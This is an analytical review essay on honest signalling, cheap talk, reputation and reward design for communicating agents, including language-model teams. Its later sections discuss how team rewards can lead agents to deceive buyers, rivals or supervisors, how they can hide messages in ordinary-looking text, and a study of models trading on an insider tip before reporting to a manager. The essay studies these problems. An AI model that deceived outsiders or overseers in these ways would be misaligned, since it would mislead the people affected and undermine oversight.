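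The partly honest code evolves more easily, but it isn't better for its users. In the example with fourteen beneficiaries, the beneficiary averages 1.11 and the donor 1.22, compared with 1.25 and 1.26 under the honest signal that costs 0.10. The donor would do slightly better with no signals, at 1.24. This equilibrium also requires that a donor that knew nothing would keep the resource, so it doesn't exist when 70% or 90% of beneficiaries are needy. As the cost of asking approaches zero, so does the share of requests that the donor grants. Partial honesty therefore explains how signals can cost less than Maynard Smith's condition requires, but not how they can work at no cost.

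*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests also developed partly informative communication.

### Learners that pay to signal

Bhuckory and Krishnamachari (2024), in *The Signaler-Responder Game*, simulated two agents that each learned to maximise their own reward. The sender had a need in 80% of rounds. If it signalled a need and the responder came, both earned 1, but each trip reduced the responder's reward by 0.8. When each signal reduced the sender's reward by 0.5, the sender learned to signal only when it had a need, and the responder learned to come.

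When signalling carried no penalty, the sender signalled only when in need in half of its rounds and signalled regardless in the other half. The responder kept coming because about eight signals in nine were still genuine. But when needs arose in only 10% of rounds, the same behaviour meant that fewer than one signal in five was genuine, and the responder stopped coming. The sender had gained nothing from its false signals but had no reason to avoid them, so a very small penalty for signalling should have been enough to keep it honest.

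Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, trained reinforcement learners on the Sir Philip Sidney game. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three sets of payoffs. The beneficiary's most common strategy was never to signal, which it learned in 46% to 83% of runs. The donor mostly learned to give or to keep regardless of the signal, depending on which served it better. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling, but their experiment can't establish this because the beneficiary was either always needy or never needy in each run, so its signals couldn't carry any information about its need.

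### Making only liars pay

Signalling can stay honest without harming honest senders, provided that lying would harm the sender. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) illustrates this with an imaginary signal that is harmless up to the signaller's true quality and lethal above it. Everyone therefore signals truthfully and no one is harmed.

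The black bib on a male sparrow's throat indicates fighting ability and takes little energy to grow, but other birds attack males whose bibs exaggerate it. Rivals can test a bib by starting a fight. A peahen can't test a peacock's tail this way, because the genetic quality it indicates shows up only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that signals will be easy to produce where signaller and receiver share interests or the receiver can check the claim, and burdensome elsewhere. They add that penalties imposed by receivers may last longer than the burden of producing a signal, since signallers evolve easier ways to produce it but can't reduce a punishment that others control. Punishment works less well if sparrows often misjudge one another's bibs, because honest birds then get into harmful fights too.

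A penalty can also rise gradually with the size of the lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds one to the Crawford–Sobel game, which turns cheap talk into costly signalling. To see the effect, let a sender that wants the action to be g too high pay kz² for overstating the state by z. If reports can run above the top of the scale, there is an equilibrium in which every sender overstates by

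z = g/k

and the receiver subtracts the same amount. At that point, exaggerating slightly more would cost the sender exactly as much as it gained. No report is literally true, yet the receiver learns the state exactly.

With g = 0.1 and k = 1, the sender overstates by 0.1 and loses 0.02 in total, about half of the 0.041 it loses in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Weakening the penalty to k = 0.1 raises its loss to 0.11, because it then has to overstate by 1 to keep the receiver from inferring too low a value. Someone who trains agents with a small penalty for false reports may therefore get large, predictable exaggerations, which the receiver can correct for only if it knows both g and k.

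### Claims that the receiver can check

In cheap talk, a sender can send any message in any state. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* contrasts this with verifiable information, where the state limits which messages are possible. It credits the analysis of verifiable information to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), whose main result is that a sender who can prove a claim may be unable to gain by hiding it.

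Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3. The seller knows its value and can either show an unforgeable certificate of it or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever it expects the machine to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 2, so a seller with a machine worth 3 would show the certificate. Silence would then mean that the machine was worth 1 or 2, and the price without a certificate would fall to 1.5. The seller of a machine worth 2 would then show its certificate too, leaving only machines worth 1 uncertified. The buyer can therefore infer the value of every machine, even though each seller wants the highest possible price. With cheap talk, every seller would claim 3 and the buyer would learn nothing.

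Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if the buyer is suspicious of silence. A buyer that keeps paying 2 for uncertified machines gives sellers of the worst ones no reason to reveal anything.

Unravelling can also stop early. If a certificate costs 0.6, the seller of a machine worth 3 nets 2.4 by showing it and only 2 by keeping quiet, so that seller discloses. The seller of a machine worth 2 would then net 1.4 by disclosing but 1.5 by keeping quiet, so buyers still can't tell the machines worth 1 and 2 apart.

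Silence is also ambiguous if some senders have nothing to show. Suppose half of all sellers have no certificate and don't know their machine's value. Sellers with machines worth 2 or 3 disclose, but those who know theirs is worth 1 can stay silent, pass as uninformed and get 1.75. *The Hidden Value of Lying* (Khalmetski, 2013) finds that experts who are averse to lying may likewise pretend to be uninformed. So punishing false statements is not enough to make an agent disclose what it knows. The receiver must also be able to tell whether the agent had the information.

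### Reputation

Many claims are impossible to check before acting but easy to check afterwards. A forager that follows a call soon discovers whether there is food, and this matters if it will meet the caller again.

In the food example, suppose two unrelated foragers call for each other until one hides a find or sends the other the wrong way, after which neither calls again. A finder that cheats gains 3 at once but loses an average of 1 on every later find, because a silent pair averages 4 instead of 5. Honesty is the better choice if the finder expects at least three more finds, so after each find the chance of another must be at least 3 in 4. The foragers don't need kinship or a shared reward, but the cheated one has to discover the deception. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which low-cost signals evolve despite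 a conflict of interest, provided that individuals interact repeatedly.

A receiver may also be unsure of the sender's motives. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who can judge those motives only by the sender's actions. A sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate information, so even a hostile one may tell the truth for a while. At some point, however, it gains more by using that credibility to deceive the receiver.

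In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) tested a game of this kind. Each sender reported one of two states to the same receiver for 20 periods, and the fifth period counted five times as much as any other. A fifth of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's action was from the true state. The receiver learned after each period whether the message had been true, so a single lie exposed a human sender.

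In equilibrium, a human sender with a clean record lies 48% of the time in the first period but only 20% of the time in the fourth, just before the important fifth period. After four true messages, the receiver should think it 65% likely that the sender is a computer, up from 20% at the start. A human sender whose record is still clean in the fifth period always lies then. About 14% of human senders should tell the truth four times and then lie, but in the experiment about 28% did. The receivers trusted them too much, and these senders earned more than the others.

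Reputation thus made hostile senders more truthful when little was at stake and helped them deceive when the stakes were high. A record of accurate reports is good evidence about the next report only if the sender would gain no more by lying now than it would have before. Knowing when dealings will end creates the same problem. A forager that knows a find is the last has no reason to call. If its partner foresees this, the threat of future silence no longer gives the partner a reason to call in the previous round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

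Reputation is weaker still when agents can easily change identities. If a forager that cheats can join a new partner who knows nothing of its past, it keeps the gain of 3 and loses nothing. The new partner could refuse to call for newcomers until they have proved themselves. A newcomer loses about 1 per find during this probation, so the probation must last at least three finds to make cheating unprofitable. Honest newcomers must serve it too. When the sender is a software agent that its owner can easily copy or rename, a reputation can restrain it only if the reputation attaches to something harder to replace, such as the owner.

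Partners could warn one another instead, but the sender of a warning may also gain by lying. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* points out that models in which agents help those with a good reputation generally assume that reports about others are free and honest. Allowing agents to deceive strategically in these reports made cooperation collapse.

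### Promises that nobody enforces

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies free promises between agents that each pursue their own payoff. Each agent can give up some of that payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Before deciding, it either signals cooperation or stays silent. The signal does not bind the sender, unlike the proposals available to agents in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*. A strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to cooperate with a partner that signals and whether to cooperate with a silent one, which makes eight strategies.

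In the simulations, 2,500 agents played with their neighbours on a network and tended to copy neighbours that earned more. Occasionally an agent picked one of the eight strategies at random, which Song and colleagues call exploration. Without it, most populations stopped changing near full cooperation or full defection. On networks where agents had about four neighbours, average cooperation was highest when agents explored in about one in a thousand updates.

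At that rate, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Agents that signalled, and cooperated only with others that signalled, formed clusters among the defectors. Inside the clusters, agents that cooperated with everyone did better still, because Song and colleagues impose a "reasoning cost" on conditional or deceptive strategies. Silent agents then exploited these trusting agents, taking their help and giving nothing back. But the silent agents cooperated with other silent agents, which let plain defectors exploit them, and the cycle began again. With less exploration, defection lasted too long between the waves of cooperation. With much more, random changes broke up the clusters before they could grow.

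The result depends on which agents can meet. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation failed without exploration, and adding exploration barely raised it. On a network, agents copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to be surrounded by other cooperators. This resembles the condition under which Hamilton's rule favours helping, except that the agents are alike because of copying rather than shared descent. The model therefore gives little reason to trust an unenforced promise from a stranger.

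Song and colleagues suggest that a moderate reasoning cost helps by weeding out agents that promise to cooperate and then defect. But a trained network may need no more computation for a false message than for a true one, in which case this protection would disappear. High cooperation in the model also doesn't show that agents are honest, since the silent agents in the third phase of the cycle cooperate with one another too.

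## The case for rewarding each message by what it contributes

Managers in Groves's model know how the organisation will pay them, so they can work out how a message will affect the total. A learning agent has to find this out by trial and error, from the reward it gets at the end of each episode (one complete run of the task). People who favour credit for individual messages accept that team reward gives the agent the right goal, but object that it is hard to learn from, because every member gets the same reward and it depends on everything the team did. They would reward each message for the difference it made.

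### How a large team hides the effect of a message

Suppose a team has n members, each of whom adds random variation with variance s² to the team's return, independently of the others. One message changes the return by d. To detect this, the sender can compare its average return over m episodes with the message and m episodes without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2ns²/m). For d to be twice as large as the standard error, the sender needs

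m = 8ns²/d²

If s and d are both 2, that means 16 episodes of each kind in a team of 2 and 400 in a team of 50, or 25 times as many. Rewarding agents with the mean of the team's payoffs instead of the sum doesn't change these numbers, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. Much of the noise comes from teammates trying out actions as they learn, and the sender can't tell whether a good result came from its message or from their experiments.

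Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that large teams learn slowly from a shared reward even when nothing is random. In their example, each of n agents has one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and learns only the team's average. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of right actions, but the average can take only n + 1 values, so each trial gives little information about which combination is right. Any method that uses only the team's reward needs at least about 0.32n/ln(n + 1) trials to guarantee a nearly optimal result. For 100,000 traffic lights that get one joint score a day, this comes to nearly 2,800 days. If the learner can see each agent's separate reward, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of n. The learner still aims to maximise the team's total, and uses the separate rewards only to see how much each agent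 contributed to it.

This is a worst case, in which every agent has something different to learn. The same problem affects artificial evolution when experimenters select whole groups of unrelated robots, because a good signaller may be in a bad group.

### Lazy agents

Team reward can also lead an agent to stop contributing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one of them is better at scoring, the team does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never gets the practice to improve. A sender could likewise learn to stay silent if its early messages confused a receiver that was already doing fairly well alone.

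This kind of laziness differs slightly from what economists call free-riding. A free-rider avoids work to save itself the effort, knowing it will share the proceeds anyway. The weaker football player saves nothing by not shooting, and is doing what has been best for the team so far. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases an observer sees an agent that does little and collects a full share. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, treats free-riding among language models with a shared reward as a direct counterpart of the lazy-agent problem. But shared reward may not always be the cause. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces laziness in one kind of language-model team to the formula that the training method minimises.

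### Why a few teammates can help

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that sharing rewards can also make learning easier. In its simplest environment, an agent that visits one place earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. An agent on its own has to connect that visit with a reward it collects later. If a teammate is already collecting at the other place, the visitor gets a share of that reward at once. Sending a message is similar, since the sender often earns nothing until a teammate acts on it.

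Radke and colleagues prove that adding teammates makes this immediate reward more likely. They also prove that as a team grows without limit, the average reward its members receive approaches a constant, so they can no longer learn anything from it about their own actions. The second result depends partly on their use of the mean, which divides each agent's effect by the team size, n. A designer could undo that by multiplying the reward by n, but the effect would still shrink relative to the noise, in proportion to 1/√n.

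Their experiments fit this account. They added two useless places to the environment and ran 50 trials for each team size. A single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%, although about a third of all moves were random. Agents in larger teams learned to value all their actions about equally and visited the first place too often. In a second environment, some agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow for others to pick. Teams of two or four did best, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river. In a third environment, where agents needed both food and water, a single agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

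None of these agents could communicate, so the experiments are about the division of labour. They suggest that the best team size for learning may be quite small, even when a larger team could do more work.

### The difference reward

An agent doesn't have to average out its teammates' noise if the trainer can subtract it. Let G be the team's payoff. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i's action replaced by a default)

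Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) that the second term doesn't depend on what agent i did. If agent i switches to a different action while the others act as before, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, so the difference reward ranks the agent's actions exactly as team reward does. When team reward is the sum of the members' contributions, everyone else's contribution appears in both terms and cancels.

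The obvious default for a message is silence. Suppose a finder in a team of twenty foragers can call a partner to its find, which yields 10 with the call and 8 without it. The difference reward for the call is 2, however much the other eighteen foragers bring in. If the partner is about to arrive anyway and the finder sends it elsewhere, the yield falls from 10 to 8, so the misleading call gets −2. The finder can learn the effect of either call from one episode. Under team reward, with s = 2 as before, it would need about 160 episodes with the call and 160 without.

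It is hard to find out what would have happened without the message, because the receiver might have acted differently and other agents might then have reacted to the receiver. A trainer with a simulator can rerun the episode from the moment of the message, with silence in its place. Foerster and colleagues note that this takes an extra simulation for each agent, and that it is often unclear what the default action should be.

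*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, by Tumer and Wolpert, describes an experiment in which the choice of default mattered. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include its inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the aim was to choose a set whose errors cancelled out. Agents with team reward found this hard to learn. The best results came from comparing each agent's action with the average over its possible actions, instead of with one fixed default. When the experimenters increased the number of agents to as many as 1,000, this was the only method that made good use of the extra devices. Results with a fixed default improved no faster than those from random choice.

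Exact credit helps an agent detect the effect of its message by subtracting the noise, but it doesn't get communication started. In a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message, so replacing one with silence changes nothing and every message gets a credit of exactly zero.

### Shares and baselines

Difference rewards can also give no credit for useful messages when those messages overlap. Suppose two foragers find the same food and both call a third, whose arrival adds 2 to the team's total. Either call would have been enough, so removing one would not change the total, and both callers get a difference reward of 0.

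The Shapley value instead gives each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the members could have joined the team (*Shapley-Coop*, 2025). Each call adds 2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each caller gets 1. The shares always sum to the total, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment fairly.

Fair shares can be poor incentives, though. Suppose that each call also lowers the team's reward by 0.5, perhaps because it attracts competitors. One call is then worth 1.5 to the team, and two calls are worth 1. Each caller's Shapley share is the average of 1.5 and −0.5, which is 0.5, so both would rather call than stay silent. The difference reward for each is −0.5, which is correctly negative because the team would do better with one fewer call. Shapley shares are also slow to calculate in large teams, although *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026)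 reports gains from a Shapley-based method for training teams of language models.

Foerster and colleagues avoid both the extra simulations and the default action. During training, they use a second network, called a critic, to predict the team's return from the whole situation and every agent's action. An agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus a counterfactual baseline, which is the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. If a forager calls half the time, and the critic predicts 10 with a call and 8 without, the baseline is 9, so calling gets a credit of +1 and silence gets −1. In a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only its surroundings, agents trained with this form of credit did significantly better than those trained with similar methods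 that lacked it. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) extends the idea by giving messages their own credit, separate from the credit for ordinary actions. The critic must then predict how the receivers will respond to each possible message.

A critic still has to learn from the team's reward, so Bagnell and Ng's limit applies to it too. It can use the available information better than an agent that sees only its own actions, but it can't add to that information. Rerunning a simulator does add information, because each run produces a new result.

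The practical benefit depends on the size of the team. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams whose members acted in turn, each seeing what earlier members had done. It compared shared reward with a method that uses regression to estimate each member's contribution, including its influence on later members. With two members, shared reward did slightly better. With ten, the teams' normalised shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.125 under shared reward and 0.102 under individual credit. The shortfall under shared reward was already 0.116 with two members, so it grew less with team size than the noise calculation might suggest.

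*Avalon-M1* (2026) offers stronger evidence against the need for individual credit. It cites studies in which agents that shared network weights learned from team reward alone and did as well as credit-assignment methods on the same StarCraft tests. The shared weights may explain this result, because if n agents in the same role run the same network, each episode tests the same choice n times, which can make up for n times as much noise. The noise calculation matters most for teams in which each member has to learn its own role separately.

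### A language model as the judge

Another way to assign credit is to have a judge decide which agents helped. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the judge. In one of its tasks, two agents have to press two switches to open a door, and the team reward goes to both agents for each press. If one agent learns to press switches first, the other can do nothing and still collect the reward.

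Lin and colleagues gave the language model a description of each step from one agent's point of view. They told it to assume that the teammate would do whatever was best for the team, and asked whether this agent's move had helped. They trained a separate network on many such judgements to score situations, and rewarded each agent by the change in the network's score. With judgements from GPT-4o, the agents learned the best behaviour in the switch task faster than agents with team reward.

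A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made too many mistakes for the agents to learn the switch task. Asking a model more than once can help, because contradictory answers push the reward towards zero instead of in the wrong direction. In a test with artificial judgements that were right 80% of the time, four judgements per step were enough for the agents to reach the best result.

These agents couldn't communicate, and the judge knew where everyone was. Judging a message is harder, because a false report can look as helpful as a true one to a judge that can't check it. Agents trained by such a judge may learn to sound helpful whether or not their reports are true. According to the survey of language-model teams, when the judge and the agents belong to the same model family, both can drift together until the judge's scores carry no useful information.

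### Measuring a message in bits

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSIR, a method that trains agents on a task where the value of each statement can be calculated, so it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion.

A team of two to four language models must choose the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, such as safety or cost, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. The agents take turns writing messages in ordinary language, and can report ratings or ask for missing ones. A parser extracts these reports and requests. Before speaking, and again at the end, each agent privately states its choice and the totals it has calculated.

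The scoring program keeps track of which ratings each agent has seen or heard. It considers every complete table that fits those ratings and calculates the proportion in which each option wins. This gives the probability Pᵢ that agent i should assign to the option that is actually best. Chen and colleagues define team surprisal as

Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ(best option)

A statement's information value is the amount by which it reduces Φ. Suppose only the speaker knows option A's safety rating, and hearing it would raise the probability that each of two listeners gives the best option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the statement is worth two bits. Repeating it to listeners who already know it is worth nothing. In training, each listener misses an ordinary message 30% of the time, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7. It also subtracts 0.01 for every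 statement to discourage repetition, which leaves a reward of 1.39.

This is a kind of difference reward with silence as the default, but it measures what an ideal listener would learn instead of what the real listener does. That avoids the babbling problem, because a useful statement earns credit even if the other agents currently ignore it. Listeners get a separate reward for using what they hear in their private choices and calculations. A request earns credit for what a truthful answer would be worth, before any answer arrives.

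Rewarding information value alone would not make agents honest, because an agent could lower team surprisal by inventing a rating that happened to point listeners towards the best option. The program therefore gives a positive reward only to statements that are both correct and supported by something the speaker saw or heard. A lucky guess gets no positive reward, and neither does an accurate repetition of someone else's mistake. A fabricated statement carries an extra penalty of 0.04. If it also raises each of two listeners' surprisal by one bit, the speaker loses 1.45 in total, mostly for the harm done. If the fabrication happens to help, the speaker still loses 0.05, so silence is the better choice.

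These rules go beyond rewarding contribution. Like Groves's managers, an agent that cares only about the team's result sometimes has reason to tell a helpful lie, so Chen and colleagues had to rule out such lies separately.

The program also never gives a supported statement a negative information reward, even if the statement temporarily makes listeners less likely to choose the best option. This can happen when the best option has one poor rating and an agent reports that rating first. When several statements in one message overlap, the program divides the message's value among them, in some cases using Shapley shares.

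### What CoSIR changed

Chen and colleagues trained three small language models in this way, with copies of the same model playing every member of the team. For comparison, they also trained each model in the same environment by rewarding only the team's final result, a method they call Outcome-RL. They then tested the models on seven other collaborative tasks, including joint decisions, mathematics and questions that require facts from separate documents. The table gives the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

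| Model | Before training | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 363.72 | 384.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 334.92 | 357.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.02 | 211.08 | 235.94 |

With Qwen3-8B, CoSIR scored on average about three points higher per task than Outcome-RL. CoSIR did better on nearly every task with all three models, although with Gemma, Outcome-RL did better on one, a group-decision test called HiddenBench. This is good evidence that detailed rewards help these models learn to work together. But CoSIR also rewarded requests, choices and arithmetic, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding statements. They also don't show what the penalty for fabrication achieved.

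Agents also shared more of what they knew after training. In HiddenBench, each agent has private facts that the team needs. Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 68.5% of these facts before training and 74.3% after, and the share also rose for the two smaller models. In one example, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one site had lost its generator and that another was the only one with a full staff, and the team chose a building with half its roof missing. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round, and the team chose the fully staffed site.

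A broader measure showed no improvement in openness. Chen and colleagues used another language model to check conversations from three of the tasks for typical failures, pooling the results for all three trained models. It found that agents withheld information in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% afterwards, although the proportion in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. This is compatible with the rise in the disclosure rate, which counts individual facts rather than assessing whole conversations. A team can reveal more facts overall and still hold back an important one. CoSIR made the agents more informative, but there is only weak evidence that it stopped them from withholding information.

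### When the sender could gain by lying

CoSIR can score a statement only when the true rating and the best option are known. The head of Groves's organisation faced the same problem. Chen and colleagues avoid it by training agents on artificial problems with known answers, and the results suggest that some of what the agents learn carries over to the seven other tasks. They acknowledge that applying the scoring method directly to open-ended work would require another way to value information.

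A more serious limitation for the question of honesty is that no agent in the rating task gains from a wrong decision, so the experiment can't show whether agents would stay honest if they did. The training may also make listeners easier to deceive. When the scoring program works out what a listener should believe, it treats every report as true unless the listener has seen the rating itself. A listener can therefore earn a high score for choosing the wrong option because it believed a false report. Trusting reports does little harm among teammates whose own rewards discourage fabrication, but it would be a bad habit in a negotiation.

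Rewarding messages individually does not in itself favour honesty. If a trainer calculates the difference reward from the finder's own payoff, the misleading call about food earns +3 instead of −2, and the finder can discover this in one episode instead of hundreds. Even credit based on the team's payoff would reward a lie to an outsider if the outsider's mistake benefited the team.

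## The case that team reward moves deception outside the team

A reward based on the team's total gives members a shared interest with one another but not with anyone outside the team. If misleading a customer, a rival or a supervisor raises that total, every member gains from the lie, and the reward gives none of them a reason to expose it.

### Two teammates and a buyer

Suppose an inspector and a seller form a team that deals in used machines. Out of every ten machines, six are sound, two have a hidden fault and two are dead. The inspector can tell which is which and reports to the seller, who describes each machine to a buyer. The price is 7. A sound machine is worth 10 to the buyer, and the others are worth nothing.

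The seller can spend 1 to adjust a machine with a hidden fault so that it runs for a day, long enough to complete the sale. Without the adjustment, it fails on delivery, as a dead machine always does. The buyer then returns it and pays nothing, but the failure costs the team 2 and the buyer 3. The table gives the payoffs from ten machines when the buyer takes every machine that the seller calls sound.

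| Policy | Team | Buyer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector and seller both tell the truth | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Inspector tells the truth, seller hides the faults from the buyer | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Inspector hides the faults from the seller | 38 | 12 | 50 |

The team does best when the inspector is honest with the seller and the seller deceives the buyer. If the inspector told the seller that a faulty machine was sound, the seller wouldn't adjust it, and the team would lose 2 instead of gaining 6. If the seller told the buyer about the fault, there would be no sale and the team would get nothing.

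The buyer still does better by listening to the seller. Buying all ten machines would lose the buyer 2 overall, while buying only those the seller calls sound gains 4. The seller's claims are useful because they exclude the dead machines, and three in four of the claims are true. The buyer would stop trusting them only if more than three in ten were false.

A lone trader who both inspected and sold the machines would have the same reason to lie, and would keep the whole gain of 6. Team reward therefore gives a share of the gain from deceiving outsiders to members who might otherwise have had none, but it doesn't create the motive. If the buyer offered the inspector a private payment for each hidden fault revealed, an inspector on a flat wage would accept any amount. One who receives half of the team's earnings would lose 3 from each cancelled sale, so the buyer would have to offer more than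 3.

Employees seem to respond to this kind of stake. AB magazine describes research led by Qiongjing Hu, using data from several organisations, in which team-based incentives made employees less likely to speak up about a teammate's unethical behaviour. The effect disappeared when the observer and the wrongdoer belonged to different teams.

### Sharing the proceeds of a lie

Sharing also halves what each member gains from a lie, so people who dislike lying might lie less under team pay. Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues tested this in Bonn and Cologne in *Lying and team incentives* (2013). Participants rolled a die in private and wrote down the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many points and a 6 earned none, so honest reports would average 2.5 points. Under individual pay, 156 people each received their own points in euros. Under team pay, 132 people each received half of the total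 points that they and an anonymous partner reported.

People invented more points under team pay, even though each invented point was worth half as much. Reports averaged 3.31 under individual pay and 3.86 under team pay. The share of people who claimed the maximum of 5 points rose from 31% to 45%. If everyone had been honest, it would have been about 17%.

People may lie more in teams because the lie also helps a partner, or because nobody can tell which of the two lied. To separate these explanations, Conrads and colleagues ran another treatment in which the two members, here called Anna and Ben, were paid differently. Anna's pay was half of her own report plus half of a computer's die roll, while Ben's was half of his own report plus half of Anna's. Anna's lies therefore also helped her partner, while Ben's helped only himself. Only Ben's pay depended on both members' reports.

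People in Anna's position reported 3.36 on average, significantly less than the 3.86 under ordinary team pay. People in Ben's position reported 3.63, which was not significantly different from 3.86. Conrads and colleagues conclude that the blurring of responsibility probably matters more than the wish to help a partner. The evidence for that ranking is modest, because 3.63 is about halfway between the other two averages and both motives could contribute.

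A learning algorithm has no conscience, so being in a team cannot make it feel less guilty about lying. But unclear responsibility for a lie would still affect trained agents if their overseers penalised only the agents they could identify as liars.

### Partners who encourage each other

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, let partners respond to each other's reports, whereas partners in the Conrads experiment never interacted. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw that report, rolled in private and reported too. If the reports matched, each player received the reported number in euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and honest pairs would match in about 3.3 of them.

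The 20 pairs with this shared payoff reported 16.3 matches on average, or 81.5% of rounds. People who played both roles alone reported 11, or 55%. When B received a fixed €1, and so no longer gained from a match, the average fell to 8.3. Fixing A's pay had nearly the same effect, even though B alone decided whether the numbers matched and still profited when they did. B players evidently lied more readily when their partner would benefit as well.

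Half of the B players with a shared payoff reported a match in every round. They included all five whose partner always reported a 6 and five of the other fifteen. In one pair, both players had been reporting 4s when B answered another 4 with a 6, perhaps to suggest a more profitable number. Players could thus use reports that gave the experimenters no true information about the die to show a partner what to do next.

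Weisel and Shalvi repeated the comparison with 236 people in the United Kingdom. Shared payoffs again produced more reported matches than a fixed payment to B, including when the experimenters doubled the stakes. Adding £2 to every payment seemed to reduce lying under shared payoffs, but the evidence was weak.

### When the lie harms a client

In both of these experiments the money came from the researchers' budget. *The dark side of team incentives* (Danilov, Biemann and colleagues, 2013) is closer to the case of a seller and a buyer. Its subjects were financial professionals who benefited from recommending lower-quality investment products. When group affiliation was strong, they recommended inferior products significantly more often under team incentives than under individual ones. But Conrads and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, note that there was no difference overall. The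 effect appeared only where teammates had social ties, so shared pay alone did not produce it.

The first meta-analysis of dishonesty in groups, *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021) by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people in 21 kinds of task. Groups lied more when the financial incentives were high, when third parties suffered no harm, and in laboratory rather than field studies. The initial results on aligned payoffs were mixed, according to a passage from the review quoted on the accounting blog Contabilidade Financeira (2022). Weisel and Shalvi found that alignment increased dishonesty, another experiment found no change, and a third found a decrease.

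Shared pay can therefore make people lie more to outsiders, but not reliably. Concern for whoever bears the loss seems to hold people back. A network rewarded only for the team's payoff would have no such concern unless something else in its training produced it.

### Competing teams and private codes

Rivalry between teams may also improve communication within them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, trained pairs of networks on a question-and-answer game. One network, the questioner, had to identify two attributes, such as colour and shape, of an object that only its teammate could see. The two exchanged symbols over several rounds, and then the questioner guessed. Both received a reward of R for a correct guess and −10R for a wrong one.

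Liang and colleagues then trained two such teams together. If only one team was right, the other's penalty grew to −100R. In some versions, each team could overhear the other's conversation or see its task. The experimenters removed this extra information when they tested the teams on new objects. They ran each version ten times.

A team trained alone answered 45.6% of the test questions correctly. With the larger penalty and overhearing, the winning team (the first to master the training questions) answered 78.3% correctly. Its actions also depended more closely on messages between teammates than those of the team trained alone.

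Much of this gain came at the losing team's expense. Its accuracy was only 28.3%, so the two teams averaged 53.3%. When Liang and colleagues trained two teams separately, the better one scored 57.8% and the other 38.3%, an average of about 48%. Competition raised the winners' accuracy well above that of the better separately trained team, but it raised the average by only about five points, and results varied widely between runs.

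Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, object that these teams were cooperating, because they helped each other start to communicate and did not compete for the same reward. The payoffs largely support the objection. A team that answered correctly received R whether its rival was right or wrong, so it gained nothing by misleading the rival. Only a team that was wrong benefited from its rival's mistake. The experiment therefore supports the claim that outside pressure can improve a team's internal code, but it does not test whether teams learn to deceive outsiders.

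A team with no motive to deceive may still use a code that outsiders can't read. Team reward depends on whether teammates understand a message, so it gives the sender no reason to make the message readable to a supervisor. Agents might also hide messages inside communication that looks ordinary.

### Teams of language models with an insider tip

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing deception of a supervisor. Its experiment put language models in a simulated investment firm. The public advice was to hold a company's shares, but an internal source had revealed that a merger was imminent. The models could trade illegally on this tip. They then reported their reasons to a manager, who asked whether they had known about the merger.

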